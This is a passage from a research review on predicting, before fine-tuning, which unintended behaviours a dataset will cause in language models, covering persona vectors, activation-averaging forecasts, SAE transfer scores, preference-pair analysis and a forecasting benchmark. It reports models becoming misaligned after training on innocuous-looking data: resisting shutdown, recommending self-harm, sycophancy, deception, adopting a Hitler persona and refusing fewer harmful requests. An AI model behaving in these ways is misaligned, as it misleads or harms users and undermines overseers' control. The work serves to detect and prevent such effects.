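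These traces seem to be spread thinly across the data. A binary coverage score is badly suited to detecting them, because a random set of 25,000 pairs would probably activate nearly all the same features at least once. Since DPO teaches the difference between two answers, a better test would measure how much more active a feature is on the preferred answers than on the rejected ones, then compare that difference between the selected pairs and a random set. For the English-only data, the test would check the features for the language that the model later spoke.

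### Old bird names and harmless biographical facts

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes broad changes of persona in models trained on harmless but meaningful facts. In the best-known example, a model trained on outdated bird names behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). Owain Evans described another example in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team trained a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts that all fitted Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite soup or composer, and the model then identified as him.

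The two datasets pose different problems for coverage. An outdated bird name is evidence of a period, and a model may well have features for nineteenth-century writing that respond to it. If so, the trait would be on the coverage list, but the auditor would find it hard to foresee that the model would write as if from that period on every subject instead of learning a few old names.

The biographical facts are harder because no single fact identifies a person. If each fact fit one public figure in ten, independently of the others, six facts together would fit only one in a million. FAC computes activations for each example separately, so a feature for Hitler could stay at zero on all 90 examples. But fine-tuning adds up small changes from every example, much as in the log-linear account.

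Running an SAE over the 90 facts one at a time, and then over all of them in a single prompt, could separate the possibilities. A feature for Hitler that was active only in the second case would show that the trait was present in the dataset but spread across its examples. For number sequences, models failed to identify the trait from thousands of examples in a prompt, which suggests that the same test would find nothing.

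Ye and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the text of a dataset often contains clues to its surprising effects. They built a system that searches for ordinary-looking datasets, each with about 150 examples, that cause unexpected side effects, and collected 6,575 of them. The side effects include resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. When asked to identify a behaviour that the data would cause, machine-learning researchers were right in 63 percent of trials on 64 datasets, where guessing would give 50 percent. A leading language model was right in 86 percent. Most of these datasets must therefore contain some clue to the side effect, even if people rarely notice it. Many of the datasets also produced their side effects in models of other families and sizes, which also suggests that the effects depend more on meaning than on one model's quirks.

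### Unpopular tastes

Tan's and Li's teams took their dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music from *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025). Woodruff fine-tuned several models on such preferences, and they became broadly misaligned although the data contained no obviously harmful material. Further tests with different kinds of preferences showed that unpopularity was the cause, so training on opinions about art is not enough by itself to cause misalignment.

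These data seem to have something in common with openly harmful advice, since Li's team found that the two produce similar misalignment directions. Tan's inoculation prompt also worked on them, which suggests that the tastes have some connection with an evil persona. But both results come from fine-tuned models, so they do not show which features the tastes activate before fine-tuning.

An answer that praises an out-of-tune recorder solo could plausibly activate features for sarcasm or provocation, which can misalign a model when researchers steer towards them. In that case, the reply that the persona feature was weakly covered would be correct for this dataset. This is easy to test by comparing how active those features are on unpopular and popular tastes, since the popular tastes are a matched control. If the features were more active on the unpopular tastes, an auditor could have been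 warned before training. If they were equally active on both, the difference would lie in how the answers affect the loss, as it seems to with the numbers.

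## Predicting side effects from the data's internal features before training

Datasets of unpopular and popular tastes probably both activate a sarcasm feature somewhere, so a useful comparison has to measure how much each one does. Several teams have tried to predict side effects from such measurements. They recorded a model's activations before fine-tuning it, then compared their predictions with the result.

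### How far the answers depart from the model's own

A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it shows a trait, such as malice, and when it shows the opposite. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used these vectors to score training data. For each request $x_i$ they took the sample answer $y_i$ and had the original model write its own answer $y'_i$. If $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x, y)$ is the mean activation over the tokens of an answer and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the projection difference is

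$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_i, y_i) - \bar{\mathbf{a}}(x_i, y'_i)\big) \cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Suppose a set of villain stories has an average projection of 3.0 on the malice vector, and the model's own stories for the same requests have 2.8. The difference is 0.2, so training on the stories should hardly change the model's character. Bad medical advice might have a projection of 0.5, but if the model's own advice has −1.5, the difference is 2.0, so training on it should change the model more. Ranking the two datasets by their malice projections alone would put the stories first, and a coverage list would probably include malice for both.

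There is a mathematical reason to use the model's own answers as the baseline. The probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to 1, whatever the weights, so

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

Training on answers sampled from the model therefore produces a gradient that averages to zero. Any nonzero average gradient from a dataset comes from the ways its answers differ from the model's. This identity is about gradients, while the projection difference compares activations, so the identity motivates the score but doesn't guarantee that it works.

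Chen and colleagues tested the projection difference on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets that elicit malice, sycophancy or invented facts, and datasets of flawed answers on subjects such as medicine, code and maths. It correlated strongly with how much of each trait the models showed after training. But the datasets came in versions of increasing severity, which makes a strong correlation easier to get than with ordinary datasets that differ only slightly. The method also requires an auditor to name the trait in advance and the model to answer every request in the dataset.

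### Adding the data's average activations to an untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues call the method behind their code forecast Manipulating Data Features (MDF). Instead of scoring the data, it imitates the effect of training on them. Let $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$ be the activations in layer $l$ at the last token of training example $i$. MDF averages these over the dataset and adds the average to the activations $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ that the original model produces on a test prompt:

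$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{a}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{a}^{(l)} + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The team makes this addition in every layer and asks the altered model the test questions. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour.

For the main test, they used data from models instructed to love pandas, New York City, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The panda data are number sequences like those in subliminal learning, and the other data are short answers to ordinary requests, such as one for a rhyme scheme. Human annotators and language models removed anything that seemed related to the loved object. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset and asked each resulting model for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows the percentage of answers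 that mention the loved object.

| Object | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

MDF's forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close to the actual changes. For Reagan, it correctly forecast a rise, but of 12.6 points when the actual rise was 89. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in any of the datasets, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning.

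MDF predicted the wrong direction for New York. Mentions of the city fell after fine-tuning on the biased data, but they fell slightly further, to 0.8 percent, after fine-tuning on the unbiased control data, so almost any training of this kind seems to remove the preference. MDF may have detected the bias correctly but missed the much larger effect of ordinary training. That effect could be partly an artefact of the test. The team counted mentions in the reasoning that Qwen writes before it answers, and training on very short answers may have shortened that reasoning, leaving less room to mention New York.

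The way the team chose $\alpha$ makes the successes less impressive. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the result for the best one, which their appendix describes as the largest value that brings out the trait while the model stays coherent. Because this method selects for the strongest expression of a trait, it could hardly have predicted the decrease for New York.

The choice of $\alpha$ also affects the size of the forecast. In one test, 100 harmless examples unrelated to safety raised Qwen's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75 to 44.85 percent. MDF forecast 46.90 percent at $\alpha = 1$, 52.10 at $\alpha = 2$ and 1.10 at $\alpha = 3$, where the text becomes incoherent. The team reported 52.10, although the forecast at $\alpha = 1$ was closer to the actual rate.

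With 100 examples that did discuss safety, adding the average at $\alpha = 2$ raised the unsafe rate to 47.25 percent, but subtracting it at the same strength also raised the rate, to 48.00 percent. If the average pointed towards unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should have made the model safer. Some of the forecast rise may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

The panda forecast is probably more than noise, because the same search produced no forecast change above the cutoff for any of the control datasets. But the team set the cutoff separately for each model and task, and recorded any smaller change as a forecast of zero. The panda result is also hard to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's finding that average activations on number sequences from prompted teachers carry no sign of the animal.

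Ordinary text may carry more of a signal. The team read the activations on the New York data as predictions of words. Near the start of each text, the city's name was no more likely than on unbiased data, but it became more likely further in. Four examples were enough to forecast some rise for Reagan. All the examples came from a biased source, though, and the team expects prediction to be harder with a mixture of biased and normal data.

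MDF's panda forecast took 449 seconds on one GPU, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. MDF underestimated the panda rate on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, forecasting 23.2 percent when the actual rate was 63.4 percent.

### Why the code forecast did not separate the datasets

MDF gave nearly the same forecast for secure and insecure code, and training on either one raised the rate of unsafe answers above the original 40.75 percent. The test used 200 jailbreak prompts, so it could have missed malicious answers to innocent questions.

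A better test might still have produced two nearly equal forecasts, because MDF adds the whole average and subtracts nothing. Secure and insecure answers share their requests, their programming language and most of their lines. Suppose the two averages share a component of length 100 and differ by a perpendicular component of length 5. Their cosine similarity would be

$$\frac{100^2 - 2.5^2}{100^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 0.999$$

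so the two altered models would behave almost identically at any value of $\alpha$. Subtracting the secure average from the insecure one would remove the shared component and leave only the difference. But this requires a control dataset, and Wang and Xu's team designed MDF to work without one.

### Features that change when the model reads examples

A model that reads a few worked examples in its prompt often behaves somewhat as if it had trained on them, an ability called in-context learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used it to guess which features fine-tuning would change. Let $f_j(x)$ be the activation of SAE feature $j$ on a question $x$, and $f_j(x \mid C)$ its activation when a set $C$ of solved training examples comes first. The team selects the $N$ features that the examples change most:

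$$D_N = \underset{j}{\text{TopN}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_j(x \mid C) - f_j(x))^2\big]$$

The next step measures how much another subject involves these features. For questions $\tilde{x}$ from that subject and solved examples $\tilde{C}$ from the same subject, the SAE-based Transferability Score (STS) is

$$\text{STS} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{j \in D_N} \big(f_j(\tilde{x} \mid \tilde{C}) - f_j(\tilde{x})\big)^2$$

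A higher score predicts a larger change in the model's performance on that subject. A simpler version of STS adds up the features' activations on the subject's questions, without any examples.

For the main test, the team fine-tuned three open models on 817 maths problems with full solutions and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subjects. They used two solved maths problems to select 100 features. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of these were also among the 100 features that fine-tuning changed most. The SAE has 28,672 features, so two random sets of 100 would share about 0.35 on average. The overlap was similar when they fine-tuned the same model on code (62) and on health conversations (57).

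The correlation between STS and the size of the change in accuracy was 0.81 for Llama, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma. The simpler version was less consistent, with correlations of 0.71, 0.90 and 0.60. For Qwen, the correlation with STS was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health. Comparing the model's activations on the training subject with those on each exam subject gave a correlation of only 0.11. Comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning gave 0.61, but this method can't forecast side effects because it requires fine-tuning the model first.

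These correlations probably overstate how well STS would do on a full set of subjects. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it only on the subjects whose accuracy had changed most and least, which inflates the correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the data followed a bell curve, keeping two to four subjects from each end of the 14 would raise it to between about 0.6 and 0.7. Someone making a real forecast also wouldn't know in advance which subjects would change most and least.

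STS predicts the size of a change but not whether it is a gain or a loss, because the formula squares every difference. This mattered little in the maths experiment, where accuracy fell in nearly every subject. Qwen lost 9.8 percent in engineering, though it gained 1.5 percent in biology. The direction would matter a great deal for a persona feature, because a change that made the model more malicious would get the same score as an equal change that made it less malicious.

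Another problem is that the selected features mostly belong to the training topic. A language model sorted the top 100 into maths, code and general dialogue, and labelled 93 percent of them maths. STS therefore seems to measure how much other subjects rely on maths features, which would explain why engineering, chemistry and physics were the worst affected in Qwen. The features that spread emergent misalignment might not be among the 100 most changed. OpenAI's toxic persona feature, which ranked 58th on the training examples, would have been included, but so would many features that looked more relevant.

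The scores still have a practical use. Zhang's team added 220 engineering and law examples to the maths data, divided in proportion to the two subjects' scores. The resulting model performed about equally well in both subjects. Its maths accuracy was 80.1 percent, compared with 81.3 percent after training on maths alone and 74.7 percent before training.

The method did poorly for reinforcement learning, which has no sample answers to put in the prompt. Solved problems from the training set did not predict well which features would change. Replacing the estimated features with those that had actually changed made the correlation strong again, but finding those features requires the trained model.

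### Preferred answers minus rejected ones

Preference data come with their own baseline. When DPO begins, the model is identical to its frozen copy, and the gradient of the loss for one pair of answers is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big]$$

Any training effect the two answers share cancels out. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire likewise measured which features are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 built to train its open Olmo models.

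Because one concept may be split over many SAE features, the team first grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave 814 clusters. For feature $g$, let $c_g$ and $r_g$ be the shares of tokens on which it is active in the preferred and the rejected answer. The difference for a cluster $R$ is

$$u_R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_g > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_g > 0.01]\Big)$$

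One request in Dolci asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world and find a dealer in some substance. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. Suppose a cluster for refusals has four features. Three pass the threshold only in the rejected answer, and one passes it in both. Then $u_R = (-1 - 1 - 1 + 0)/4 = -0.75$, so training on this pair teaches the model to refuse less.

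The team groups pairs with similar content and compares the average of $u_R$ inside each group with the average outside it to find where in the dataset a concept is rewarded or penalised. This comparison removes general tendencies, such as preferred answers activating more features, which may happen because they are longer. Another version starts from the requests and looks for concepts that the preferred answers favour more on one type of request than on others.

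### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for a general audience, presents the method as a way to predict which behaviours training will amplify or suppress, with an R² of 0.9. More specifically, this figure measures how well changes in clusters of SAE features could be predicted from the preference data. Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to requests from Dolci from Llama-3.1-8B before and after DPO, ran the SAE over both sets, and compared the change in each cluster with the predicted change. The R² was 0.9 for the analysis that starts from the answers and 0.58 for the one that starts from types of request.

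The figure therefore describes features of the model's answers, not a grader's judgement of its behaviour. The requests came from the dataset the model was training on, so even any left out of training would cover the same mix of topics, and the result is not evidence about unfamiliar topics. The team reports R² as a measure of correlation, so it shows that clusters with larger predicted changes tended to change more, but not that the predicted and actual sizes matched.

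Within these limits the result is a strong one, and separate tests support it at the level of behaviour. The analysis had found that Dolci often rewards compliance with unsafe requests. After DPO, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests, which are not part of Dolci. Four narrower behaviours also increased as predicted:

- flattery in response to pseudo-profound physics questions
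- a peculiar kind of fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links to answers on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented

The fan fiction is about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, which kills the fish. Ai2 (2026) points out in its account of the work that nobody had to think of this behaviour before the analysis found it. With persona vectors and MDF, by contrast, an auditor has to choose a trait or a test question first.

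In all these cases, though, some group of training pairs openly rewards the behaviour. Finding such a group among 260,000 pairs is useful, but it differs from predicting that insecure code will make a model praise dictators. In the study's closest example to a broad effect, the team deliberately rewrote 5 percent of the training data so that the answers mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated tasks. Goodfire reports that the method identified the goblins in the data. The share of rewritten examples would have poorly predicted how often the trained model mentioned goblins.

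A forecast from one dataset can go wrong when earlier training data also shaped the behavior. The team filtered the odd fan fiction out of the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The earlier supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar stories. The model already tended to write them, and preference pairs about other fan fiction may have been enough to strengthen that tendency.

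Features can also be hard to separate. When the team suppressed one kind of formatting during training, such as bold text, other kinds, such as emojis and tables, usually became rarer too. A forecast that treats each cluster separately would miss such effects, and emergent misalignment may be a large one.

### Which questions will go wrong

A forecast for a whole dataset doesn't show where the damage will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looks at individual test questions and how closely their activations resemble those of the training requests. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the original model's activations at the last token of a test question, minus the average for the training requests. Let $P$ be the projection onto the 128 directions along which the training requests vary most. The overlap is

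$$\frac{\lVert P\mathbf{a} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the question differs from the average only in ways that training requests also differ from one another, and 0 if it differs only in other ways.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code or risky financial advice. They measured overlap as how well the shifts in the training requests' activations could reconstruct the shift in each test question's activations. Questions with more overlap shifted in more similar ways. In layer 32 of 64, a curve based on overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in this similarity, while overlap with random directions explained about 3 percent. The relation was much weaker in the last layer, where the curve explained 26 percent, and when the researchers averaged over all of a question's tokens instead of using the last one.

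The overlap predicts that fine-tuning will affect a question in the same way as the training requests. It doesn't predict that the answer will be harmful, because the calculation leaves out the sample answers, which determine how the shift changes behaviour. The secure and insecure code datasets have the same requests, so they have the same overlap, just as they have the same distances in Li and colleagues' analysis.

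In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured the original model's activations on each question along 150 random directions and fitted a regression from these measurements to the answers' scores. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 22 to 52 percent of the variance in scores. For 1,414 everyday questions, the typical error fell from about 26 points to about 20.

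This prediction uses activations from the model before fine-tuning but scores from the model afterwards, so it isn't a forecast for a new dataset. It could still save some testing by letting an evaluator grade a sample of questions and estimate the rest. It also suggests that some questions are riskier than others even before fine-tuning. In the same study, the scores of the pretrained model, which had no safety training, correlated with those of the misaligned models at about 0.30.

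### Whether the learning schedule changes the outcome

The forecasts in this section don't account for the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives some evidence that this omission may be harmless. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with schedules in which the learning rate fell smoothly, restarted or moved in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, since that run would have learned the task with less of a side effect.

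With only 24 test questions, the scores in such pairs differed by up to 19 points out of 100. With 320 questions, the largest difference was about 2 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Runs with lower loss were generally less aligned, and the correlation between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions was 0.84. For this model and dataset, knowing the schedule would add little to a prediction of alignment based on how well the model would learn the advice.

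This may not hold for insecure code, which Schreiber and Goldstein's models mostly learned before any misalignment appeared. Bad financial advice may be more like their medical data, where the models became misaligned as they learned.

### Contrast, direction and the starting model

The table compares the forecasts on secure and insecure code with identical requests. Only MDF's entry in the last column was measured in the studies above; the others follow from the formulas.

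| Method | What it subtracts | Distinguishes a rise from a fall | Secure and insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection difference | The model's own answers | Yes | Should differ if the insecure answers lie further along the trait |
| MDF | Nothing | In principle, but the choice of $\alpha$ favours rises | Almost the same forecast |
| STS | The same question without examples | No | Could differ, but only in size |
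| Preferred minus rejected | The rejected answer | Yes | Should differ if each insecure answer were paired with its secure version |
| Prompt overlap | The average training request | No | Identical |

Subtracting a baseline removes the features that secure and insecure code share, which are most of the features they activate. Minegishi and colleagues' measure of similarity to toxic features also depends on a contrast with secure code. But the baseline has to involve the answers. Prompt overlap also subtracts an average, yet it doesn't distinguish the two datasets.

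The calculation also has to preserve whether a feature strengthens or weakens. A sum of squares, as in STS, could not show that the assistant persona had weakened. Projection differences can be negative, so they could in principle identify answers that move a model away from that persona.

How much fine-tuning can change depends on the starting model. Mentions of New York could fall by 72 points because Qwen mentioned it so often to begin with, and the fan fiction survived filtering because Llama had already learned to write it. Projection differences account for this most directly, because the model itself answers every request.

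Comparing training data with what the model would have written can matter even when a good control dataset exists. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* includes two sets of human answers to the same chemistry questions, the most popular and the most unpopular. Both caused broad misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. Comparing the two sets with each other could explain only the additional misalignment. To find out why the popular answers caused any, a forecaster would have to compare them with the model's own answers.

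## How well forecasts hold on new models, datasets and values

Most of the forecasts described so far covered only a few datasets, and in some cases the researchers chose a setting after seeing which value worked. Three studies from 2026 scored forecasts on hundreds or thousands of cases. The largest, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested a forecaster on models and datasets that were not used to develop it.

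Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception and resistance to shutdown. Each question asks how likely fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset is to make one failure mode more common. Ten of the datasets each contain examples of one failure in one subject, such as invented statistics in medical answers. Six contain correct answers on subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real fine-tuning corpora, and in most of these 16, flawed examples make up 10 to 50 percent of the data.

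### When a failure counts as having emerged

For every failure mode, the team wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer is that their instinct is spot on. A model answers each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

A failure has emerged if the change passes two tests. The first is a significance test on the 200 pairs of before-and-after rates. With so many pairs, a rise of only half a percentage point can pass, so the second test requires the average rise to exceed a floor that depends on how the model responds to harmless training:

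$$\tau = \hat{\mu} + K\hat{\sigma}$$

To find this floor, the team trained the model on each of the six sets of correct answers and recorded how much the failure rate changed each time. These changes have mean $\hat{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$. The team set $K$ separately for each model so that harmless training would exceed the floor at most 5 percent of the time. If harmless training raises sycophancy by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and $K$ is 2, the floor is $0.4 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.0$ point. A rise of 0.8 points would then count as ordinary drift, however significant it was. The floor guards against the problem that spoiled MDF's forecast for New York, where almost any training changed the answer.

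The forecaster was trained on the 12 weaker models and tested on the five strongest, using nine datasets that were also new. This gave 426 test cases, and the failure emerged in 95 of them. Six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, a corpus of chatbot conversations, so they are less varied than nine unrelated datasets would be.

### Asking frontier models directly

The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The team first gave 17 leading language models 100 of the training examples, the definition of the failure and the rule for deciding whether it had emerged, then asked each for the probability that it would emerge. The table compares these models with other forecasters.

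| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own change | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four signals described below | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0 percent. Giving two of the models up to 350 examples did not improve their forecasts. The target models' poor self-forecasts may be weak evidence about their self-knowledge, because these models were weaker than the ones making the other forecasts.

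### The four-signal forecaster

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the forecast into parts. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 rows of the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some of the rows and rates how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. Four numbers then go into a logistic regression:

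- $\alpha$, how often the failure emerged in past training runs on other models and datasets
- $\gamma$, the rating for the failure in question
- $B$, the highest rating the dataset received for any failure
- $b$, how often the model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning

After scaling each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the forecast is

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(-1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b)$$

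where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For a case with average values throughout, this gives 12 percent. Raising $\alpha$ by one standard deviation increases the forecast to 27 percent. Raising both ratings by the same amount increases it to 48 percent.

$B$ has by far the largest weight, so the forecast depends mainly on how strongly the data push in any bad direction. The ratings $B$ and $\gamma$ have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects, and the negative weight on $\gamma$ doesn't mean that teaching deception makes deception less likely. Dropping either rating leaves the AUROC at about 0.80, while dropping both lowers it to 0.736. Dropping the past frequency $\alpha$ instead lowers it more, to 0.655.

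But $\alpha$ is the same for every dataset, so an auditor can't use it to identify dangerous ones. Among cases with the same failure mode, $\alpha$ alone scores exactly 0.5. Adding $b$, which differs between models, raises the score to 0.700, and adding the ratings raises it to about 0.79. But within a single dataset, the ratings don't improve on $\alpha$ and $b$ in predicting which failures will emerge. Reading the data shows roughly how harmful a dataset is overall, but the forecaster relies on past runs to predict which failures will follow. This fits the pattern of emergent misalignment. In this benchmark, the correlation between $B$ and the number of failures that emerged was 0.79.

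The forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time on the balanced test. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.134. That is about 23 percent lower than the 0.173 from always forecasting 22.3 percent, the share of test cases that were positive. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well with the same signals, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score, 0.206, was worse than the constant forecast's.

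The result held across different choices of test set. Over 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

### What a text-based forecast means for internal features

The ratings come from language models reading text, and $b$ comes from the target model's answers, so none of the four signals uses activations. A method based on internal features is therefore worth the extra work only if it improves on an AUROC of 0.80 or predicts cases that a reader would miss.

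The flaws in the ten flawed datasets are subtle but visible in the text, so a reader has a good chance of spotting them. The team kept an answer only if GPT-5 could identify the intended failure in it and judged that a safety reviewer would not flag it. The benchmark has no number sequences generated by a biased teacher model, and a text-based forecaster would probably fail on such data.

Chen and colleagues did not compare their forecaster with any method that uses internal features. They say that MDF needs activations, which are not available for proprietary models, and that such models make up much of their test set. But only one of the five test models, GPT-4.1, is proprietary. They treat $b$ as the nearest substitute for MDF and report that it scores 0.410 on its own. This score is not evidence against MDF, because $b$ does not use the training data. Projection differences or MDF could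 be run on the four open models and added to the regression as a fifth signal.

Such a signal might help most with effects specific to one pairing of model and dataset, where the current forecaster is weakest. In the training cases, the failure mode explained 8 percent of the variation in outcomes, its combination with the dataset explained 33 percent, and its combination with the model explained 19 percent. The remaining 40 percent includes these pairing-specific effects and measurement noise. The forecaster can capture little of the pairing-specific effects because three of the four signals do not depend on the target model. Projection differences depend on both the model and the data, so they could in principle capture more.

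### From multiple-choice questions to conversations

The team scored the forecasts on multiple-choice questions, which it calls a proxy, and did not score them against open-ended behaviour. Choosing a sycophantic answer from a list differs from flattering a user in conversation. Some of the changes were also very small, with an average shift below one percentage point in 15 percent of the cases that counted as emerged after training on anything but the harmless sets. Leaving these cases out did not lower the forecaster's score.

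The team used open conversations to test whether the forecasts could help remove harmful examples from UltraChat before fine-tuning. A language model with access to the forecasts removed 244 of 1,000 examples. All four models in the main comparison then showed less added misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than after training on the full set, though most of the differences were tiny. Removing 244 examples at random worked even better for GPT-4.1 but made the smaller Qwen3.5-4B worse.

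For the conversations, the team used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 questioned GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns and graded how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average over 1,500 conversations was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the full data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two are statistically indistinguishable. Clean UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove, so this is a weak test of the forecasts, but it gives no reason to expect them to help much in ordinary data cleaning.

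The forecaster can also assess only the failure modes that someone has already named. Ye and colleagues have used a more open-ended prompt, in which they show a language model a whole dataset and ask it to list the most likely changes in behaviour, including on unrelated requests. Such a list could include a failure that no one had thought to check for.

### How training on one value affects others

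Narrow training can also have side effects when its purpose is good. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model to follow one value changes its adherence to others. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They trained models on 49 of these, one value per model, and tested each model on all 66 with scenarios in which two values conflict.

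Let $a$ be the original model's average score for following value $v_2$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ its score after training on value $v_1$. Each entry in the resulting 49 × 66 matrix is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

If a model's score for honest feedback is 0.6 and training on another value raises it to 0.8, the entry is 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall to 0.3 gives −0.5. *may research note* used an earlier version of the formula for a pilot with nine values. That version always divided by $1 - a$, which exaggerates losses in values the model already follows closely. A fall from 0.95 to 0.5 would score −9 under the earlier formula, compared with −0.47 under the new one.

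The team computed eight such matrices by training four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tried to predict the entries from five ways of representing a value, all computed without the trained models. The simplest was a text embedding of the value's description. Another applied the same embedding model to example answers that support or oppose the value. The other three used persona vectors, the gradient of the DPO loss, and the difference in weights between two quick fine-tunes. For each method, they predicted that the more similar two values' representations were, the more training on one would strengthen the other.

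Similarity between descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the matrix, compared with 0.45 for the best methods based on activations. Two values can therefore have similar descriptions without affecting each other much in training. Embedding the text of the example answers did much better than embedding the descriptions, though not as well as the best activation-based methods. Much of the improvement seems to come from looking at behaviour instead of a summary of it.

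No method of this kind could reach a correlation of 1, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions and the effects of training may not be. Training on honesty may affect tact more than the reverse, for example. To estimate the resulting limit, Liu and colleagues correlated each matrix with a symmetrical version of itself, which gave 0.89. Squaring the correlations shows roughly how much of the variation in rank they account for, which is about 20 percent for the best method and 79 percent at the limit. Asymmetry therefore explains only a small part of what the predictions miss.

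The same vectors partly predicted how consistently models kept to combinations of values. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values each, inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation, and tested whether the model still kept to them. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar persona vectors kept to them more consistently, with a correlation of 0.43. For similarity between descriptions, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

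### What carries over between models

The eight matrices resemble one another much more closely than any prediction resembles them. Their average rank correlation is 0.76. It is 0.87 to 0.94 between matrices from the same training method, even across model families and sizes, and 0.58 to 0.69 between matrices from different methods. Running all 49 trainings on one small model would therefore predict the side effects in a larger one far better than comparing persona vectors would, provided both models were trained with the same method.

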